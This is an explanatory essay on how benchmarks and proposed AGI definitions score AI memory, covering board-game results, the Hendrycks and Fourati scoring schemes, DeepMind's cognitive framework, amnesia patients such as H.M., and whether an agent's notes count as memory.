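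Part of Astra's first high score came from one card, which lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel that the game is supposed to test. Earlier models had used the card but never found out how much it could do. Epoch banned the card in September because it did not want to measure whether a model can find "one weird trick". Tests on several other leading models found that the ban had no significant effect on their scores.

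The ban is debatable. Players learn from experience to find powerful cards that others have overlooked, and the best human player used this one too. But a single discovery is little evidence of whether a model steadily gets better at the rest of the game. The ban also came after the human players had finished, so Astra's published score is from a run without the card, while the best human score is from games with it. The two scores are therefore not strictly comparable.

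Scores also depend on when the software compacts the context. Epoch tried compacting at 250,000 tokens and at about 90% of each model's context window. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, a difference of nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.4 to 4.3 points higher with the lower limit. This setting can therefore change a score by as much as most frontier models gained from practice in October. Epoch now uses 250,000 tokens for every model except the Fable series.

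Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark, reviewed the benchmark's first version at the end of July. It praised the game as a test of play but was more critical of it as a test of continual learning, which it said the benchmark "frustrates and weakens" by not drawing out what models can do. It pointed out that models could learn only through notes and compaction summaries, and suggested switching these off to measure their effect. Epoch responded with the two-playthrough runs. Models still take notes in those runs, so the comparison measures the value of practice more than the value of notes.

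The auditors found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of general strategies. They suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch declined both suggestions because it wants to know whether a model does these things without being told. It also declined to use the same compaction method for all models, since people will mostly use each company's own. Epoch accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that current models could learn. A developer who built in regular reorganisation might get a higher score from the same model.

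## How do proposed measures of AGI score memory?

A high score on LongMemEval or Epoch AI's board game is evidence of only one ability. Judging how close a system is to AGI requires choosing which abilities to measure and how much each one counts. Two methods published in October 2025 gave GPT-5 overall scores of 57% and 24% from almost the same ten scores, and most of the difference came from a single zero for memory.

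### A broad battery, then a search for failures

In 2023, Shane Legg described his own test for AGI to Patel. It first compares a system's performance with measured human performance on tasks from across the range of human thinking. Since no list of tasks can be complete, once the system matches people on a good range of them, testers deliberately look for things that people can typically do and the system cannot. If they try hard and find nothing, Legg would call the system an AGI for all practical purposes. He would not accept any single achievement as proof, such as finishing Minecraft or getting a perfect score on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions.

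Memory has no fixed weight in this test, because one clear failure in the second stage is enough to fail the whole test. An assistant that cannot remember on Tuesday whom it met on Monday would fail even if it were good at mathematics.

Legg had earlier tried to define intelligence without reference to people. In his 2008 thesis, he measured a system's performance across all the environments that a computer could produce, with simpler ones counting for more:

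intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × performance

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the theory gives no reason to prefer any particular language. There is also no general way to compute K. Legg told Patel that he had come to see human intelligence, in the kind of world people live in, as the most natural reference point. Later measures of AGI also use people as the reference point, but their designers still have to choose the weights.

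In November 2026, Google DeepMind started a project that resembles the second stage of Legg's test. The project includes Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 prompts that tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). A three-week hackathon offers $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that the leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Single prompts are a poor way to detect forgetting, though, because a system can only forget something it was given earlier.

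### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and turns the idea of a broad battery of tests into a score out of 100. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

The categories come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to more than a century of cognitive tests. Factor analysis identifies groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at remembering pairs of words also tend to be good at matching names to faces, psychologists treat both as signs of a common ability. The theory places general intelligence at the top, followed by broad abilities and then dozens of narrow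 ones. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow it, at least loosely.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and made each worth up to ten points. The table shows their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
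| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Three of the ten abilities concern memory, and GPT-5 earned eight of their 30 points. Only one of the three, long-term memory storage, tests whether a system keeps something new. Working memory covers what a system can hold during a task. A system can earn the ten points for retrieval with what it learned in training. Six are for fluency, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute, and four are for not making things up, for example when asked about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never took place.

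### What a system has to remember days later

Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory storage into associative memory (4 points), meaningful memory (3 points) and verbatim memory (3 points). These contain nine kinds of item.

| Part | What the system has to remember | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | Which name or details go with a face, voice or person | 2 |
| Associative | A user's preferences and corrections | 1 |
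| Associative | A procedure with several steps | 1 |
| Meaningful | The gist of a story | 1 |
| Meaningful | The gist of a film | 1 |
| Meaningful | Specific events and their context | 1 |
| Verbatim | A short text, such as a phone number or limerick | 1 |
| Verbatim | A set of words or images | 1 |
| Verbatim | A diagram or layout | 1 |

For most items, the question comes after "48 hours' worth of experiences". In one example, the system is given a new 3,000-word story and must answer questions two days later about its plot and its characters' motives. The system must remember preferences for a week. If a user mentions a new weight in passing, the system should use it a week later to calculate the user's body mass index. In another example, a user now works at Y instead of X, which is nearly the same case as Tom's move to the hospital.

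The examiner must ask every question in a new session and switch off external tools such as internet search. Without the new-session rule, a model could earn these points with a long context window, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as working memory. They do not define how much text or video makes up 48 hours of experience for a machine, so two examiners could give very different tests.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all three parts. The rules make this result almost certain for a model on its own, because a new session clears the context and ordinary use does not change the weights. ChatGPT could save facts about its users before GPT-5 came out, but researchers disagree about whether saved notes are part of a system's memory or an external tool.

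Episodic context recall, the item on specific events, is the closest to episodic memory in the strict sense and is worth one point in 100. The examiner might ask the system to summarise conversations it had with a user a week earlier, or ask "Did I talk to you about X before or after Y?" Tom would earn credit towards the two points for associations by remembering Marta's name when he sees her face, and towards the single point for events by remembering their introduction at the coffee machine. But all ten storage points involve material that the system receives after training, so they cover much of what Legg said was missing in 2023.

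Understanding long videos is also worth one point, under visual working memory. The system watches a film of up to three hours and answers basic questions, including some that the film does not answer. One question about *Wicked* is who took credit for levitating Nessarose. The system does not have to watch the film live, so this item tests only part of what Legg called understanding streaming video. Another item, worth one point under memory retrieval, requires live video or screen input, but it tests how quickly a system can name the objects in a slideshow.

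A system could therefore fail the items on episodic context and long video and still score 98%. But it would not be an AGI by this definition, which requires 100%. The small weights matter mainly when people use the total score to judge how close a system is to AGI.

Nobody has officially updated the scores, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their definition is a list of tasks that people grade by hand, and they accept that graders may reach different totals. The zeros for memory storage don't measure the memory that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had in late 2026.

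### What a single zero does to the total

The total score is the arithmetic mean of ten percentages. GPT-5's scores average 57%, and would average 67% if its memory storage were perfect and nothing else changed. A system with no long-term memory could reach 90%.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total score can hide a serious weakness. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten component scores along with the total.

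Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the formula. He objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. The alternative starts from the generalised mean of the ten scores, each written as a number s between 0 and 1:

mean(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. For a system with only two abilities, scored 1 and 0.25, these three means are 0.625, 0.5 and 0.4.

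The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is zero, because multiplying by one zero wipes out everything else. This would also make it useless for tracking progress, since the result would stay at zero however much the other nine abilities improved. Fourati therefore averages the generalised mean over all values of p from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ × ∫ mean(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati starts from an average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total Hendrycks and colleagues published, but the difference hardly affects the result.

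He also simulates a model that scores 30% on memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else, and its coherence score is much higher than GPT-5's. The table extends this comparison, using the published scores that average 57%.

| GPT-5's memory storage score | Average | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 10 | 57% | 0% | 23% |
| 1 out of 10 | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| 3 out of 10 | 60% | 54% | 54% |
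| 10 out of 10 | 67% | 61% | 61% |

The first point for memory storage raises the coherence score by 25 percentage points, while the other nine together raise it by 13. If an examiner gave GPT-5 the one point for episodic context recall, its coherence score would double. It is hard to believe that a system with one point for memory is so much closer to general intelligence than a system with none.

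The size of this jump depends partly on a technical choice. The formula breaks down at zero when p is negative, so Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth, which he considers small enough not to affect the results. This is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of zero. Using a hundredth instead would make GPT-5's coherence score about 36%, even though nobody can measure memory precisely enough to tell the two values apart.

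As supporting evidence, Fourati notes that the coherence scores are close to the models' results on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These are only two comparisons on two unrelated scales. AI systems have also since scored much higher on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams in that year's competition scored above 85%, and the best scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. Each puzzle is independent, so a system can do very well without remembering anything from one day to the next.

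Fourati's objection to averaging is still good. Getting better at calculus would not make Tom's assistant more useful to someone who relies on its memory. But how much a missing ability should lower the total score depends on what the system is for, which can't be determined by choosing a value of p.

### Human percentiles and no total

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, by Burnell, Legg and colleagues, avoids the problem by not giving a total score. It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

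Memory has five parts: semantic, episodic, procedural and prospective memory, and forgetting. Episodic memory has sensory, temporal and spatial parts. For Tom, these might be Marta's voice, the order of their two meetings and where he left his keys. Prospective memory is remembering to do something at the right moment. Tom would need it to hand back his parking permit on his last day at the office.

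Hendrycks and colleagues include no separate item for prospective memory or forgetting, although their items on preferences and corrected facts test similar abilities. The DeepMind framework also covers how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately.

Burnell and colleagues put video understanding under visual perception and define it as the ability to understand events in a moving scene. The definition does not require the system to keep up with live video. They leave response speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to measure it for every faculty. Without that measurement, a system that took an hour to understand a minute of video could get full marks.

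First, the system does a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and they should be private so that no developer can train on them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each.

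Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles for an AI system. A system below the human median on at least one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions from this result.

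Most people would fall short of the median on at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (0.5^10, or 1/1,024) would be above the median on all ten. The real share would be higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. A system that scored above the median on all ten would be more evenly capable than a typical person.

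Even without a total score, averaging can hide a weakness, because each faculty still needs a single score. Language models know far more facts than any person, and Burnell and colleagues count this knowledge as part of memory. If a system recalled more facts than 99% of people but fewer events than 99% of them, a simple average could put its memory near the middle of the human range. Hendrycks and colleagues give general knowledge its own ten points, so the zero for storing new memories stays visible. Burnell and colleagues mention more sophisticated ways to combine the tasks, but they do not say how much episodic memory should count. Testers would have to publish a separate score for episodic memory to show the gap Legg described in 2023.

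The framework paper gives no results for any system, and the profiles it shows are hypothetical. It describes existing benchmarks as not good enough to produce real profiles, partly because many of the best are public and models may have seen the answers in training.

### A competition without a memory track

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition on Kaggle, a Google site for data science contests. Entrants had a month to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. Memory was not one of them. Prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of four overall winners.

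Google planned to announce the results on 1 June. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon says that a benchmark built with a partner won a track prize for executive functions. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, won one of the overall prizes. The article, an opinion piece, also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that an AI had written another winning entry, but it gives no evidence for this beyond the reaction on the forum.

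Entries in the learning track may also have tested some memory, since a system has to retain what it learns at least briefly. But the competition was not designed to produce a test of whether a system remembers particular events a week later.

### Objections to human categories and equal weights

Both measures take their categories from research on people, and those categories may not suit machines. Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people. Almost every healthy adult can remember meeting someone yesterday, so a question about it would reveal few differences. This may be one reason CHC theory has no separate category for episodic memory, and why Hendrycks and colleagues had to put their item on events under "meaningful memory", next to stories and films. A test built from differences between people can easily give too little weight to an ability that nearly everyone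 has, even if a machine lacks it completely.

Burnell and colleagues also object that "short-term memory" and "long-term memory" name mechanisms in the human brain that may have no equivalent in an AI system, so they leave how a system remembers out of their framework. By that standard, a system with an extremely long context window could get credit for remembering last week, but it would get none under the new-session rule.

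Hendrycks and colleagues use human categories because, they argue, people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They regard heavy reliance on long contexts as a workaround that uses a lot of computation and stops working when a task takes days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues also start from human abilities, but accept that some may not matter for machines and that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving through laser scanning. They call their ten faculties a hypothesis and say that researchers still have to show how each one affects performance on real tasks.

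The equal weights are easy to criticise, because there is no obvious reason why reaction speed should count as much as reasoning. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. In people, scores on reasoning puzzles predict scores on other mental tests well, which might justify giving reasoning more weight. Nobody knows whether the same is true of AI systems, so they did not assume it. They agree that other weights could be reasonable.

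Burnell and colleagues also complain that earlier measures of AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out parts of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. The first complaint is partly about labels. Hendrycks and colleagues have no category for social skills, but their other categories include tests of them, such as reading emotions in faces and working out what somebody else knows.

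The second complaint is more serious for memory. Some items in the battery are scored against human results. For example, a system earns nothing on a set of visual puzzles unless it does at least as well as the average person. But the memory storage items have no such comparison, and some are probably too hard. One requires a system to recall at least 90% of 10 to 20 words after two days, with few wrong additions. Most well-educated adults who saw 20 words once would fail, although they would easily remember being shown a list.

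## Does general intelligence require episodic memory, and do notes count as memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues compared an AI system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage to a person with amnesia. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested people with nearly this combination of strengths and weaknesses. Their cases are the best evidence on how much of intelligence survives without memory for events.

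### H.M. and nine other patients

In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed part of the brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides, from a young man known as H.M., whose epileptic seizures drugs had failed to control. Scoville and Milner (1957) report in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* that H.M. could not find his way to the hospital bathroom or recognise the staff after the operation. Ten months after his family moved house, he still didn't know the new address. He once ate lunch in front of Milner, the psychologist who tested him, and half an hour later could not remember having eaten.

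Yet his IQ was 112, up from 104 just before the operation, perhaps because he was less drowsy. Milner's tests found no loss of perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. He scored 67 on a memory test that, like an IQ test, has an average of 100. His IQ stayed high, at 116 when he was 44 and 112 in his early seventies, according to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*.

Scoville and Milner examined ten patients, and seven completed both tests.

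| Patient | Memory loss | IQ | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | Severe | 112 | 67 |
| D.C. | Severe | 122 | 70 |
| M.B. | Severe | 78 | 60 |
| A.Z. | Moderate | 96 | 84 |
| M.R. | Moderate | 123 | 81 |
| I.S. | None | 122 | 125 |
| E.G. | None | 93 | 90 |

I.S. still had her hippocampus, and E.G. had lost it on only one side. Most of the other patients had been too ill for detailed testing before surgery, so H.M.'s two scores are the clearest evidence that the operation spared intelligence.

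A person can do well on an IQ test while forgetting each question on reaching the next, because most questions need only working memory and knowledge from long ago. The patients with severe memory loss still had this kind of working memory. They could hold a three-digit number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted them, but they forgot it as soon as the subject changed. IQ tests had also missed other kinds of brain damage. *Hebb and Cattell*, a history of intelligence research, describes a man whose IQ rose from 83 to 94 after surgeons removed both his frontal lobes. The psychologist Donald Hebb and the surgeon Wilder Penfield concluded that the tests were inadequate.

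### Growing up without memory for events

H.M. had learned to speak, read and reason long before his operation, so his case can't show whether a person could acquire these abilities without episodic memory. That question is more relevant to building an AI system from scratch.

Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997), in *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory*, described three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, which occurred at birth in one, by age 4 in another and at age 9 in the third. All three had severe amnesia for everyday events, but they attended mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. The researchers concluded that episodic and semantic memory are partly separable, and that only episodic memory depends fully on the hippocampus.

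In a 2020 review, *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, Duff, Covington and colleagues dispute this. They point out that researchers had used laboratory tests to measure the three patients' memory for events, but had measured their knowledge after years of repeated exposure at school and at home. In later laboratory studies, people with this condition, developmental amnesia, learned new facts more slowly than others and remembered fewer. H.M. did worse still. In one experiment he learned none of eight unfamiliar words, such as "quotidian", in 20 trials, while healthy participants learned them in about seven on average.

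The three patients' hippocampi were also 43% to 61% of normal size, so some useful tissue may have survived. However, Duff and colleagues cite a suggestion that a loss of about 40% in size means nearly all the cells are gone.

Both sides can be right about different kinds of learning. The three cases are good evidence that a person who forgets most events can still build up ordinary knowledge by encountering the facts often enough. They are much weaker evidence that such a person can learn a fact normally from one exposure. Language models are an extreme case of learning by repetition, since their training repeats common facts in a great many wordings.

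### Imagining new scenes

Memory for events might also be necessary for abilities that IQ tests leave out, such as imagining events that haven't happened yet. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested five men with amnesia and ten healthy men of similar age, education and verbal IQ (103 and 104 on average). Each man had to imagine ten scenes, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay, and describe them in as much detail as he could. A card on the desk reminded him of the scene.

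The researchers scored each description for richness on a scale from 0 to 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy men 45.1. The patients mentioned fewer objects, sensations and thoughts, and their scenes tended to be separate images that did not fit together in one space. Giving one patient relevant photographs, sounds and smells did not help him, so the cause was probably not a failure to think of suitable details.

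Other observations are consistent with this. When H.M. was asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial", according to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*.

But one of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes as well as the healthy men did. He had dense amnesia and had lost half the volume of both hippocampi, though some of the remaining tissue was still active (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010, *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*). H.C., a woman who has had amnesia since early childhood, can also imagine future events, according to *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*. *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) found that patients did about as well as other people at working out how events might have gone differently.

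If P01 could imagine a beach but not remember last week, remembering events is not strictly necessary for imagining them. Hassabis and colleagues suggest that both depend on a more basic ability to bind details into a coherent scene, and that P01 had enough working tissue left for it. An AI system could have this ability without any record of its own past. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, needed no such record to write 200 chapters of invented events for one of the memory tests described earlier.

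### What a job requires

If general intelligence means performance on tests of reasoning, language and knowledge, H.M. had it, and an AI system could have it too without remembering anything from one session to the next. Under that definition, patients like H.M. are a reason to interpret GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage as the lack of one important ability rather than a lack of general intelligence.

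The answer changes if general intelligence means managing a life or holding a job. H.M.'s mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was, even when he had used it the day before, and he could not reliably get home alone. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a PhD student with a verbal IQ of 116 who had to abandon his degree because of his poor memory.

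Other patients have managed better. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* reports that A.Z., whose memory loss was moderate, earned her living as a domestic worker. She could describe the furniture in a house where she had worked for two days but did not know her employer's name. *Imagining Other People’s Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory* reports that H.C. finished mainstream high school, formed a normal number of close relationships and was engaged at 23. She had left a culinary course after a year.

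It is hard to say how much of this difficulty comes from losing memory for events. A new address and the place where the lawn mower is kept are facts, and H.M. could not learn those either. His life might have been far easier if he could still learn facts quickly and had lost only the ability to relive the day he learned them. The developmental cases come closer to separating memory for facts from memory for events, but they include only three young people and H.C., whose families and schools probably helped them a good deal.

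Whether an AI system needs lasting memory depends largely on how much of its job carries over from one day to the next. Tom could ask an assistant without it to translate a letter from the hospital, because everything the assistant needs fits in the context window. But to manage a year of shift swaps, the assistant would need some way to find out what it had agreed to in March. Burnell and colleagues think that falling behind people in any of the ten faculties they list would show that a system lacks the generality of human intelligence, but they accept that researchers still have to establish how each weakness affects what a system can do in practice.

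All of this requires the right information at the right time, which a file of notes can supply without the assistant having to relive what happened in March.

### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept notes or long contexts as a substitute for memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness. They object that these contortions hide the weakness and create a "brittle illusion of general capability", which can lead people to expect AGI too soon.

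Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of a strength compensating for a weakness is the use of long contexts. Developers load a whole codebase into the context window, using the model's large working memory to make up for its missing long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this is expensive, works poorly for tasks that last weeks, and can overload the model's attention.

Their second example is retrieval, which they think conceals two problems. A model that looks up a fact may be unable to recall reliably what it learned in training. More seriously, it may have no memory of its own experience that it keeps and updates. They accept that a system can search private documents as well as public ones, but they think this is still fetching facts from a database and no substitute for an integrated memory that supports learning and long-term understanding.

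Their rule that examiners must start a new session and disable external tools fits this view. Internet search is the only tool they name, and they do not discuss notes the system wrote itself. A strict examiner would remove those notes, so any system that stores its memories as text would score zero, however well it served its users.

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is strongest when the workaround fails. An assistant that finds the old parking permit but not the sentence about Tom's new job is brittle in the way they describe. The argument is weaker as an objection to notes in principle. They would accept a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, as a possible long-term memory. An adapter is also an added part that software can remove, so being separate from the original model can't disqualify a text file. The difference would have to be in what each enables the system to do, and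 so far adapters have done worse than text at letting a model use new facts.

### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools and modules, partly because companies often don't disclose how their products work and an outsider may be unable to separate the model from the software around it. They also argue that results for the model alone would be of little use in judging a product that people always use with its memory switched on. They add that the human brain, too, has modules with different but interconnected functions.

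They concede that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends on its harness. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. This is a real problem, since changing only the harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up a historical event on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues would decide case by case which tools to allow, and at least give the human comparison group the same ones. Access to the same tools would make a large difference in tests of episodic memory, since the people who played text adventures for EMemBench answered nearly three times as many questions correctly when they could search the record of their games.

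Testing a whole system requires deciding what counts as part of the system and what counts as outside help. ChatGPT's saved memories are clearly part of the product. A folder that a developer attaches to Claude through Anthropic's memory tool is harder to classify, because the model writes the notes but the developer provides the storage. Internet search is not memory under any sensible definition, even when it is built in.

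### Otto's notebook

Philosophers were debating whether a person's notes count as memory well before AI systems kept notes. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

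Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Their general principle is that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it plays a role that people would readily call cognitive inside the head. They apply this to Otto's notebook but not to every book on the shelf, because he has the notebook with him whenever he needs it, can find things in it easily and trusts it without checking. They are less sure whether he must also have accepted the information at some point in the past.

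An obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers answer that nobody says Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, so adding a belief about the notebook explains nothing more about Otto.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that using something constantly does not make it part of the mind, just as a carpenter's relying on a hammer all day does not mean the hammer does carpentry. They also argue that marks on paper, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people agree on how to read them.

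Robert Rupert objects on more scientific grounds that human memory has characteristic patterns that notebooks lack. For instance, people who have learned one set of word pairs have trouble learning new partners for the same words, but Otto can write the new pairs in his notebook. If psychologists put notebooks and brains in one category, they would find few laws that hold for both.

Rupert's objection is a good reason to keep Otto's notebook out of a theory of human memory, but it applies less well to machines. A system that stored events perfectly in its weights would also lack many of these features of human memory, and hardly anyone would deny that it had a memory. Adams and Aizawa's point about meaning would count against far more than notes, since people also disagree about whether anything inside a language model has meaning of its own.

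Otto's notebook stands in for semantic memory, because the museum's address is a fact. To stand in for episodic memory, it would have to record his visit, including when he went, whom he met and what happened first. Otto could write that down too. Reading it later would tell him what he did, but he might not re-experience the visit, and Tulving's definition of remembering requires that he does.

### An agent that answers from its notes

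Suppose an agent handles Tom's messages and shifts for a week and writes its own notes. The following Monday, in a new session, it correctly answers every question about the week, but it could answer none of them without the notes.

An agent that relies on notes gets no credit for storing memories when it is tested without them, but it gets full marks when the whole system is tested, provided the notes are part of the product. Clark and Chalmers would probably favor the second result, because the notes are always available, easy to use and trusted. The scores differ completely even though nobody disputes the agent's answers, so the answers cannot settle which test is right.

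People, too, can answer questions about an event correctly without remembering it. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes patients who use general knowledge to answer such questions and can therefore seem to have no memory problem.

Speed is the least useful criterion for deciding whether notes count as memory. An agent may need several seconds to search its notes, but people also take time to recall where they were last Wednesday, and faster hardware could remove the delay without changing anything else. A slow memory is still a memory, even if it is inconvenient in conversation and useless for catching a falling glass.

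Unprompted use matters much more. When Tom sees Marta's face, her name may come to him without anyone asking for it. An agent with notes finds her name only if it is already searching them or has software that does so. If Tom mentions that he'll drive to the office on Friday, a good colleague would remind him that he no longer has a parking permit. An agent that brings up the permit only when he asks about parking has only a searchable record, and poor results on tests of unprompted recall suggest that this is true of many current agents. People forget to mention things too, so an agent's failure rate should be compared with theirs.

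Integration is harder to fake. If the agent has integrated the fact that Tom works nights, it should use that fact in every task where it matters. It should stop booking morning calls, expect slow replies before noon and question a 9 a.m. dentist's appointment, without needing a separate note about each. An agent that can list four rejected forms but sends a fifth with the same mistake has not integrated what it recorded. But this is partly a test of learning, and people with excellent memories for events sometimes fail it.

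The best evidence of how a memory works is the errors it makes. People tend to remember the gist of an event but get details wrong, and may merge two similar mornings into one, whereas notes tend to preserve details exactly but omit whatever seemed unimportant at the time. Brief notes would rarely record which of Tom's colleagues wrote to him first on Wednesday, so an agent that could answer every question, including unexpected ones like this, would need something close to a full transcript. It would then remember more than any person could, and its errors would come mainly from searching the transcript badly.

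Of the four, unprompted use and integration bear most directly on whether notes can serve as memory, because they distinguish an assistant that knows Tom's situation from one that can only look it up. If an agent matched people on both, Hendrycks and colleagues would have little basis for calling its capability an illusion. Whether it stored its memories in weights or in files would still matter for cost, privacy and deletion, but would be a poor reason to give it a score of zero.

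One difference would remain, because Tom could copy the folder to a second agent, which would answer the same questions just as well without having done anything that week. Copying it is convenient when a company replaces the underlying model. But if memory is a return to one's own past, as Tulving held, even perfect answers are no evidence that the agent remembers the week.

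## What would a fair test of episodic memory look like?

A test can measure whether a person or an AI system knows what happened, where, when and in what order, and uses that knowledge at the right moment, although correct answers cannot show that anyone relives the past. Existing tests each cover some of these abilities, but they rarely put people and AI systems through the same events.

### Three days at an invented front desk

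Suppose each participant, human or AI, works as the new receptionist at a fictional company. The participant answers text messages from colleagues, watches live video from a camera at the front desk, and directs visitors. During the first two-hour shift, about 50 scripted events take place, half of them visible only on camera. In one, a courier in a green jacket leaves a parcel behind the desk for Marta.

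The second shift, a day later, has 50 more events, many of them similar. For example, another courier leaves a parcel for Luis beside the lift. On the third day, 48 hours after the start, the participant comes back for what seems to be another shift. After half an hour, the work stops and the questions begin.

The events are invented and private so that no model can know them from its training. Running a script on a commercial assistant sends it through the company's servers, so testers would have to replace the script regularly. Psychologists have a similar problem with patients who have already heard the stories in a memory test, and *Development of alternative versions of the Logical Memory subtest of the WMS-R* describes new stories for use in Brazil.

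Using both text and video helps distinguish poor memory from poor vision. Nobody can pause or rewind the video, so participants have to notice an event before they know it matters. The AI system starts each shift in a new session, and each run uses a new account so that nothing remains from earlier runs. Because similar events happen on the second day, remembering "a parcel" is not enough.

The questions come without warning because people who expect them will rehearse. Examiners in the standard test of story recall also do not tell people that they will have to repeat the stories later, according to *Release of cognitive and multimodal MRI data including real-world tasks*. The AI system's instructions should not mention a memory test either.

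A surprise memory test works only once on each person, so adding a test after a month would require a second group of people. Testers can save a copy of an AI system's memory and restore it before every question. This also stops one question from giving away the answer to another.

### Seven things to ask about

The table gives an example of each kind of question and names AI tests that already include something similar.

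| Kind | Example | Similar questions in |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Did a parcel come for Marta on the first day? What did it look like? | LongMemEval |
| Place | Where did the courier leave it? | EMemBench |
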